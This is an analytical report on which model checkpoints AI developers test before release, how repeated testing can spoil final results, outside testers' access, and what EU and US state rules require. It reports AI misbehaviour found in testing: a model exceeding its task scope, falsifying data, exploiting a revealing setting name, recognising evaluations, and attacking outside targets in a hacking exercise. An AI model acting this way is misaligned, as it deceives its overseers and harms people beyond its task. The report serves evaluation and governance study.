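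Jain's explanation suggests why it did not. A model that stops at every obstacle stays within its scope but is lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Training that makes a model more persistent can therefore also make it more likely to exceed its scope.

OpenAI's stated reasons concern the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability that earlier tests had missed. This case and the change in Claude Opus 4 after its early snapshot suggest that developers need to repeat behavioural tests on the release candidate, even when they can reuse some earlier capability results.

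### Can repeated testing spoil the final test?

A developer who tests throughout training will try to fix whatever goes wrong. The writer nostalgebraist objects that this can make the final test result almost meaningless. He was criticising Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, which described running the same tests on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released checkpoint will pass whether it has become well behaved or has only learned to behave in the situations that the tests cover. A more capable model might recognise the tests and hide its real tendencies.

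Luck alone can produce a pass. Suppose that ten checkpoints all misbehave in 20 percent of situations, and the developer tests each one on 100 scenarios. The standard error is 4 percentage points. On average, the best of ten results from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the best checkpoint will appear to misbehave in only about 14 percent of situations. If the pass mark is 15 percent, a single checkpoint has a 13 percent chance of passing, but the developer can improve the odds by testing more of them:

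| Checkpoints tested | Average result of the best one | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 18% | 24% |
| 5 | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 14% | 75% |
| 20 | 13% | 94% |

These figures assume independent results. Successive checkpoints have a lot in common, so the effect would usually be smaller. The checkpoints' true rates may also differ. If they vary about as much as the measurement error, roughly half of the best checkpoint's apparent lead is real, and choosing it is still worthwhile.

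Using more scenarios reduces the effect of luck. With 400 per checkpoint, the best of ten checkpoints would look only about 3 points better than it is. The more serious part of the objection is that training may have taught the model to handle exactly the kind of scenario being tested, in which case adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

Members of the Anthropic team that wrote the report disputed his account, saying they had not pushed hard to make the model pass and that their testers kept changing their methods rather than using a fixed set. One of them conceded that changing methods only postpones the problem, because a company could also keep training until its best testers ran out of ideas. Another argued that the early tests were reassuring, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. This supports testing early, since a less skilled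 version may reveal a tendency that a later one can conceal.

Some evidence suggests that repeated tests remain useful. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model on tests derived from real incidents also made it behave better in actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one of its tests tended to do better in production too, although behaviour differed between the two settings. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed, so repeated testing had not guaranteed a pass. But all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, whose tests are in question.

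### How far the objection applies to capability tests

nostalgebraist's argument is about misalignment tests, where developers train for a good result. With capability, they mostly train for higher scores. A developer who releases the checkpoint with the best scores will tend to overestimate its ability, which is the safer error when the aim is to rule a capability out. Success is also harder to dismiss as luck. A model that has carried out a complete attack can carry out that attack, however many checkpoints failed before it.

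The objection does apply when a developer wants a low score. Suppose a model can answer 50 percent of the questions in a dangerous field, and the developer tests it ten times with 100 different questions each time. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 42 percent. If the threshold is 45 percent, a developer who reports only that score will seem to have ruled out the capability. Publishing every result would prevent this. The same problem arises when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keeps adjusting the method until the model fails a particular quiz. The model may have lost the answers to that quiz but kept much of the other dangerous knowledge.

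Refusal tests are closer to misalignment tests, because developers train models to pass them. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks that earlier testers found, to check that its defences still stop them. But it needs attacks that played no part in the training to find unknown weaknesses, and providing them is one purpose of the new round of red teaming that OpenAI described before the launch.

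### Keeping some tests for the end

The usual reply to the objection is that the developer should use one set of tests throughout training and run another only on the release candidate. In the invented example, the checkpoint that seemed to misbehave in 14 percent of situations would average 20 percent on fresh scenarios. The second set should also differ in kind from the first, or a model that has learned to pass the first may pass both.

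OpenAI did something similar for Astra's hacking ability. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In this case, contamination would have made the model look too capable, and the new test confirmed that the ability was real.

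Holding tests back makes the final result less precise. If a developer has 200 scenarios and keeps 50 for the end, its standard error, at a true rate of 20 percent, is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for all 200. The developer also can't use those 50 scenarios to spot problems during training. A held-out test also works properly only once. If the model fails and the developer uses the failure to fix it, the test has become part of the training process, as nostalgebraist himself points out. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If it uses the failed tests to guide that work, it will need other tests to judge the result.

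Outside testers could keep tests that the developer's training staff never see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce, an independent research group, look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. One of the Claude Opus 4 report's writers said there were no tests that the team had deliberately ignored until the end, although it gave less weight to those that had heavily influenced training.

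## Which checkpoints do developers and outside testers use today?

Developers describe the version they tested in different ways, and some don't specify it. The table below covers developers' own tests. The Grok entries come from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra entry comes from the main chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI described its 2025 practice in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, and the last three rows come from a later comparison by the same institute.

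| Model | Version in the developer's own tests | Did the tests cover the released version? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 flagship | An earlier checkpoint | Automated tests only |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Checkpoint not specified; a helpful-only model as well for some biology tests | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Several safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots | Yes, as a release candidate |
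| xAI, Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | A near-final checkpoint | No repeat described |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | The final checkpoint "unless otherwise stated" | Yes, with possible exceptions |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | The released version | Yes, but no tests listed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro; Meta, Llama 4 | Version not listed | Not listed |
| DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No dangerous-capability tests listed | No |

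The institute credits Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, with testing the version it released, but lists no biology or hacking tests for that model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lists Google's question sets, hacking exercises and expert baselines, but not the version Google ran them on. Readers need to know both the tests and the version tested to judge what the developer checked for and how much the model changed afterwards.

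### What a "yes" can mean

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the released version of their latest flagship model was the same one used in the final round of safety tests. They could answer yes, no with all further changes described in the model's documentation, or no without such a description. Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI all answered yes, but OpenAI explained that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and confirmed the automated results on the final one.

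OpenAI's answer is defensible if the confirmation run counts as the final round. But a company would have given the same answer whether it had run every test on the final weights or repeated only an overnight question set. A company that tested a near-final checkpoint, repeated nothing and carefully described every later change would have had to answer no, even if it had disclosed more than the others.

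OpenAI's explanation mentions only automated results. OpenAI had not repeated the slower tests with people for o3-mini, and nothing in the survey answer suggests that it did so this time. The explanation also doesn't give the size of any difference between the two checkpoints. It would have been more informative if OpenAI had stated which tests it ran on which version, which ones it repeated, and how much the scores changed.

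The Future of Life Institute's later comparison uses the same unqualified sentence to list GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6 as tested on the released version. The GPT-5 entry may be accurate, since the model came out after the survey. But readers can't tell from identical entries whether the four companies did the same thing.

The survey also asked companies whether they had fine-tuned their models on dangerous tasks to see how capable they could become. OpenAI and xAI said they had not, and OpenAI considered helpful-only models sufficient for a hosted service. Zhipu AI chose the most thorough answer option, which was fine-tuning in at least three high-risk fields, and named biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and politics. Going by this answer alone, Zhipu AI did more than OpenAI, but without published results, people outside the company have to trust that the answer is accurate.

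### xAI's near-final and final checkpoints

xAI was unusually direct about Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker relative of Grok 4. All the evaluations in xAI's report used a near-final release checkpoint. The statement is clear, but xAI describes neither the later training nor a confirmation run, so a reader has no basis for estimating *g*.

Seven months later, xAI reported results for Grok 4.20 on the final deployed checkpoint "unless otherwise stated". This is an improvement, but the dangerous-capability results may be an important exception. xAI reports them "before safeguards are implemented", and elsewhere in the report it counts refusal training as a safeguard. If xAI tested a version without refusal training, that version was not the deployed checkpoint. If it only switched off the filters around the deployed checkpoint, refusals may have lowered the scores. xAI does not explain which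 it did.

xAI also offers Grok 4.20 in a multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together. It ran its dangerous-capability tests only in single-agent mode, where the model solved 53 percent of the hacking exercises in CyBench. The weights may be the same in both modes, but several agents can try different approaches and check one another's work. For the multi-agent product, the single-agent score is therefore best read as a lower bound.

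xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot, which they used to probe the model's refusals and to look for deception and scheming. These are the properties that late training changes most, as the Apertus models' refusals showed. One of xAI's own results also shows how a gain in one area can weaken another. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 percent of automated agent tests, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes this to better instruction following, which often improves late. If some of that improvement came after the early snapshot, the outside testers would have found the model safer in this respect than the one xAI released. xAI's report doesn't name the testers, give the length of their access or present their findings.

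### When several versions have different scores

According to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots as well as the release candidate. Testing multiple versions can reveal a trend during training, and it separates the effect of refusals from the effect of further training. If the versions score differently, though, evaluators have to decide which score counts.

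OpenAI faced that question with GPT-6 Astra. It ran new tests of biological design, a skill relevant to its Critical threshold, on both Astra and a helpful-only model:

| Biology test | OpenAI's warning level | Astra | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predicting which cells certain coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
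| Predicting the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only model did better on two of the three tests and worse on the third. For the protein test, OpenAI says it reports the higher of the two results. The choice hardly matters here because both models are well below every warning level.

With snapshots of different ages, even the highest score can be too low. Suppose an early safety-trained snapshot scores 40 percent, a helpful-only snapshot from the same date scores 52, and the safety-trained release candidate scores 46. The later training added 6 points, and removing refusals from the early snapshot added 12. A helpful-only version of the release candidate would then score about

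52 + (46 − 40) = 58 percent

although no tested version scored above 52. If the threshold were 55, a developer who used the highest measured score would wrongly rule the capability out. The estimate assumes that refusals cost both safety-trained versions the same number of points. If the release candidate refuses more often than the early snapshot did, the true figure is probably higher than 58.

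Anthropic has since adopted an arrangement that avoids part of this problem. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and offers it only to a few trusted partners. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes their successors as the same model, with classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful content) added to Fable.

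If the weights are identical, a capability result for Mythos applies to Fable without adjusting for differences in training. Testers don't need to check that the two are equally capable, as they would with a separately trained helpful-only model. The classifiers can only remove abilities, so a user who bypasses them gets at most Mythos's abilities. But Anthropic still has to run the tests on the final weights, and Mythos itself may still refuse some requests.

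### What can be inferred about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's report on o3-mini listed which tests used the near-final checkpoint. The main chapters of its Astra report contain no such list and describe no confirmation run. But OpenAI says it built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, which suggests it ran those on the final model.

OpenAI also ran at least one dangerous-capability test on unfinished versions of a model. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find any that would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one in each set would. OpenAI staff read the transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had inferred this from a setting name in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. Repeated testing during training can therefore reveal faults in a test before anyone relies on it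 for a release.

The results of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, allow a rough check on whether Astra changed late in its development. Both SecureBio and OpenAI used SecureBio's set of 322 virology questions. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint and left out the questions that the model refused, which gave 57.8 percent. OpenAI reports 55.8 percent with refusals marked wrong and 63.1 percent with refusals counted as correct. Astra must therefore have refused about 7.3 percent of the questions, and leaving those out gives

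55.8 / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 60 percent

The gap of about 2 points could easily come from chance or from differences in the testers' software, so it isn't a sign of a large change between the two versions. But both versions may have been pre-release checkpoints, and a virology quiz can't show whether Astra improved at hacking.

### What outside testers receive

Independent testers depend on the developer for access, and they usually get it shortly before the release. OpenAI describes what several of them received for Astra:

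| Tester | Version and access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A near-final, "representative" version for three days, with readable reasoning and high-volume access for two of them | The model often wrote that it was being tested |
| AISI | Version not specified; raw reasoning visible; limited time | It did not finish its agent tests of how well people can monitor the model |
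| SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two versions with safeguards | It was uncertain whether the model's best answer would work in practice |
| Irregular, a security firm | Version not specified; isolated environments without public internet access | It observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | A test service that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked a request | They found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |

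The word "representative", like "basically identical" in OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times, comes with no figure that an outsider could check.

Apollo collected a great deal of data in three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Apollo was concerned that Astra might behave differently outside a test. Astra's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. With more time, Apollo might have built scenarios that seemed more realistic to Astra, but more runs of the same scenarios would not have helped.

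AISI had to leave out some of its slower tests. It completed four that did not require the model to act as an agent, including one that measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. People have less to monitor when a model needs less written reasoning. AISI did not have time for the tests closest to the harm in question, which would have checked whether Astra could evade monitoring during agent tasks, so it made no claim about that.

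Access also affects what testers find. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of real software and hardware targets, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They let it use its highest reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task). They supervised the work but gave the model no ideas.

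Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to develop an attack that worked on the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have doubted that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. The contrast suggests that an outside tester's failure to find a capability means little unless the tester had time and computing power comparable to the developer's. It doesn't show that Irregular's tests were weak, because the targets differed and the checkpoints may have differed too.

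In jailbreak testing, similarly, the four private organisations found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, but it could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 AI chip. OpenAI then added defences against these jailbreaks. Such fixes change the product even if the weights stay the same, so any earlier test was run on a slightly different system.

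Outside testers can also find problems that the developer's own tests miss. In OpenAI's test with hard hacking tasks and a tempting shortcut, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercise, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. AISI can't yet tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its behaviour.

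Summaries of outside tests often leave out details needed to weigh the results, such as which checkpoint the testers used and how long they had it. In the summary of its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic covers METR's testing in one sentence, describing it as consistent with its own assessment. METR's agreement is stronger evidence if it had weeks with the release candidate than if it had a few days with an early snapshot.

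### Releases that rely on another model's tests

Developers also release models without running the full set of tests on any version of them, because a related model has already passed. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra. It ran the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Sol but not on Luna. OpenAI explains that Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on all four tests for the lower High threshold:

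| Biology test | High warning level | Astra, refusals marked wrong | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Faults in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

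Refusals can distort this kind of comparison. Astra, the flagship, is far more capable than Luna, the cheapest model in the family, but its ordinary score on the test of hands-on knowledge is lower. Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 of the 60 questions. If OpenAI had used ordinary scores to decide which models needed further tests, Astra would have looked less worrying than Luna.

OpenAI gives a single score per test for Luna and does not label it as adjusted for refusals. If OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Luna's scores are upper bounds, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would, if anything, overstate Luna's capabilities. If not, Luna may have scored lower than Sol partly because it refused more. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's good safety results may reflect refusing too much.

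The inference also assumes that a model worse at laboratory troubleshooting is worse at biological design. That is plausible when one model is weaker at everything, but models don't always rank the same way on every biology test. SecureBio found that Astra had the highest score it had seen on the virology questions, yet did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another set of biology questions (61.6 percent compared with 67.6 percent). OpenAI's decision about Luna was probably right, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 0.30 on the protein test and 0.43 on the coronavirus test, far below the warning levels. On a fourth test, about predicting which virus shells assemble successfully, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, much closer to the warning level of 0.600.

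xAI made a similar argument for Grok 4 Fast. xAI found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of Grok 4 and left its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks unchanged. On CyBench's 40 hacking exercises, Grok 4 Fast solved 30 percent, compared with the 43 percent that xAI later listed for Grok 4. But on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hacking, Grok 4 Fast scored 81 percent and Grok 4 scored 79. The difference is small, and the Grok 4 figure may come from a later run. CyBench is also closer to a real attack, so the comparison mostly supports xAI's conclusion on hacking.

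The evidence is much weaker for nuclear and radiological risks, because xAI reports no tests of either for Grok 4 Fast. The company relied instead on the model's general similarity to Grok 4, so readers have to infer that Grok 4 Fast is no more dangerous than Grok 4 in fields where xAI did not test it. The hacking and biology scores came from a near-final checkpoint, so readers also have to infer that later training did not change the model much.

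Anthropic used a more capable model, Fable 5, as the reference for Claude Opus 5. The summary of the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), published in July, describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had assessed as very low, and reports that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. This argument is stronger than the one for Luna or Grok 4 Fast in one respect, because Anthropic also looked for new problems in Opus 5 itself. Because the comparison is of overall capability, Opus 5 could still be ahead of Fable 5 in a particular skill.

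Such an argument can also become out of date even if neither model changes. In its later report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, explaining that recently disclosed incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. If an assessment of one model supports the release of another, a developer that revises the assessment also has to review the release.

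## What do laws and standards require?

Neither the European Union nor the three American states with laws on frontier models explicitly require every dangerous-capability test to run on the final version of a model. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because a developer that follows it has to justify relying on earlier results. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure and leave the choice of version to the developer.

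### Which version the EU Code covers

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Developers may try to comply with the Act in some other way, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that they have complied.

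Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". The assessment always covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. For this assessment, "model" includes the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions that are widely used. Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists", so a developer doesn't have to train one.

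This definition seems to include the final checkpoint, which is normally the most advanced version. But the developer need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". This exception probably lets a developer reuse earlier results if it can show that later training hasn't made them misleading. It could also be read to exclude every result from before training continued, but then it would cover almost nothing.

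The chapter also requires an "appropriate" safety margin that takes into account "capability improvements after the time of assessment" (*g* in the sum *S* + *e* + *g*) and possible "under-elicitation of model evaluations" (*e*). The Code sets no figure for either, so two developers could test equally old checkpoints, choose very different margins, and both claim to comply.

The developer must justify its choice in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the risk would no longer be acceptable, and explain how scores compare "across the model versions". If a developer tested both a near-final and a final checkpoint, the AI Office should therefore learn how much their scores differed. The public may not learn this, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where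 that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Even the AI Office may not see the comparison until after release. It normally gets the report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days later. In that case the developer must send an interim report without delay, with its justification and safety margins but not the full test results.

The Code also says testing should be given adequate time, and offers at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. That period includes designing or adapting the tests, so repeating an existing test should take less time. The same standard applies to outside evaluators. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which would be hard to call adequate by this measure, although the 20 days are not a fixed minimum.

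### When another model's results may count

A developer can also rely on a different model that it has already assessed. Under the European Commission's Code, the new model may be "similarly safe or safer" than this reference model with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

| What the developer compares | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ways the model could cause harm | The developer foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" |
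| Scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks | "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's scores |
| Design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | No known difference that could foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk" |

The second condition is very demanding if read literally. If the new model is exactly as capable as the reference, each is equally likely to score higher on any one benchmark. Across ten independent benchmarks, the new model would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating the reference on none of them. So the allowance for a negligible error is essential, but the Code doesn't define it. The developer may also disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and it has to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors.

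OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Luna, which relied on the model scoring lower than an earlier one, resembles this test. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 would not be enough by itself, because it was about overall capability and the Code requires a comparison on each relevant benchmark. Grok 4 Fast scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on questions about hacking, so xAI would have to argue that the difference was negligible or didn't matter.

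The reference model must also either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report submitted to the AI Office. In both cases, the developer must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so it could qualify without the full assessment, even though some of its testers had less than a week to test it.

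These conditions don't clearly prevent a developer from comparing each new model only with the one before it, which would let small gains add up. Suppose each model scores 2 points higher than the previous one, a gain the developer considers minor. After five releases, the newest model would score 10 points higher than the original reference model. A cautious developer would keep comparing new models with the original.

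A developer whose model qualifies as similarly safe does not need independent outside evaluators before release and does not have to give them access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-month updates to its report. But the Code contains no general exemption from the developer's own assessment before release, so quick benchmarks alone would not be enough unless earlier results were still appropriate.

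A developer could rarely use a near-final checkpoint as the reference for the final one, because each version counts as a separate model in these comparisons and an unreleased checkpoint would need its own completed assessment and report. The exception for results that are still appropriate fits this case better.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped by relying on the first. The dependent model can apparently stay on the market during that time, unless the developer has grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable too.

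### Tests during development and after release

Between full assessments, developers following the Code must run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use, but must justify their choice. If one of these evaluations gives a worrying result, the developer must broaden or deepen the assessment or carry out a full one. A confirmation run on the final checkpoint would fit well as a lighter-touch evaluation, although the Code doesn't specifically require one.

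After release, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in capability through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". A developer could therefore have to reassess a model whose weights have not changed, for instance after connecting it to much better agent software. It may also have to update the report after a serious incident or near miss, or when better testing methods cast doubt on old results.

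If a deliberate change to a model requires an update, the developer must finish the update and the full assessment that supports it before offering the changed model. The developer can reuse anything that is still appropriate, as it can before a first release.

For its most capable models, a developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe. The exception for upcoming releases suits a company that releases models quickly, but it could leave the report on the older model out of date while people still use that model.

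Outside testers have a stronger right to access the released version after launch than before it. The developer must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators could check whether results from a near-final checkpoint still held, but only after the public had the model.

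### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law. OpenAI commits to running a set of automated tests before deployment but doesn't specify which checkpoint it will test. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. As an example of a safety margin, it says it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out.

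On retesting, OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in several places:

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests at trigger points | Developers "will continuously" assess risk, including with these tests | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Regular review of the report | An updated report at least every six months, with exceptions | A decision every six months on whether to update |
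| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Deliberate change to a released model | Any required assessment finished before the changed model is available | An update after an assessment, with no deadline tied to release |

Because of the word "materially", OpenAI could decide that a 3-point gain from an update isn't a material change and leave the report as it is. The differences don't prove that OpenAI breaks the Code, because the document is a public summary of a longer framework. OpenAI also lists the release of an updated model as a possible trigger for quick tests, which would cover many of the important cases.

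The gap is wider for harmful manipulation. The Code requires every developer to assess this risk and to set measurable levels of capability for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after deployment may address the risk better than testing beforehand. It describes its approach as exploratory and has not yet published such levels, so the question of which checkpoint to test hardly arises.

### Disclosure laws in three American states

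The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators.

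A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't specify which version they must test, require them to disclose which version they tested, or prohibit them from using results from another model.

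SB 53 also leaves each developer to explain how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could use a rise in benchmark scores as its criterion, and another could use an amount of extra training compute. Outsiders can at least compare the published criteria with what each company does.

A voluntary promise about testing can still become legally binding, because the law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to do a confirmation run on the final checkpoint, skipping that run breaks the law. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, since a commitment only to "appropriate testing before deployment" would be much harder to break.

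Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A report that presented a near-final checkpoint's results as the released model's could break this rule if the difference was large enough. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that called two checkpoints "basically identical" would have a much better defence if it had compared their scores.

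SB 53 covers some earlier checkpoints when developers use them internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Giving a checkpoint to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a public report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has nearly the same rules as California's law on transparency reports and substantially modified models. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Like California's law, it doesn't specify which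 version of a model to test. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The RAISE Act also creates an office that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to state which checkpoint produced each result. Its authority to require tests on the final checkpoint is much less clear, because the powers the act spells out concern reporting and publication.

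Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, with audits starting a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's summary of the bill as passed, *IL SB0315* (2026), also lists required reports on new or substantially modified models. The details that follow come from an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

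Under that text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published reports. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

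An auditor could therefore find out which checkpoint the developer tested and compare it with what the developer promised in its framework. This would improve on public reports that don't name the version. But the auditor only has to check the developer's compliance, not run dangerous-capability tests. If the framework allows tests on a near-final checkpoint, the developer can pass the audit without testing the final one. An annual audit may also come many months after a release.

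### Guidance without legal force

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote, is a second public draft of federal guidelines. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, describes them as voluntary best practices for the whole life of a model, with a new appendix on evaluation methods. The guidelines may help a developer who estimates one model's capabilities from those of others, but following them would not replace the evidence that the EU Code requires.

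The advice in the Frontier Model Forum's papers is also voluntary. The Forum advises developers to test a model identical or very similar to the deployed one. This is the most direct guidance in any of these texts on which version to test, but the Forum doesn't define "very similar". For slow trials with human participants, it accepts results from comparable models. STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting evaluations, is relevant to the simpler question of whether a reader can tell which version the developer tested.

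### A case with three more weeks of training

Suppose a developer tests a near-final checkpoint of a model, trains the model for three more weeks and releases it in Europe and the United States. Suppose also that all the state laws are in force and the developer is large enough for them to apply.

| Text | What the developer must do about the three weeks of training |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Show that the old results are still appropriate and that the safety margin covers the later gains, or test again before release |
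| California, SB 53 | Publish its risk assessments by the day of release; repeat tests only if its own framework requires it |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a framework that describes its approach in detail |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, and let an auditor check its compliance each year |
| NIST, Frontier Model Forum, STREAM | Nothing by law; under the Forum's advice, make sure the two versions are identical or very similar |

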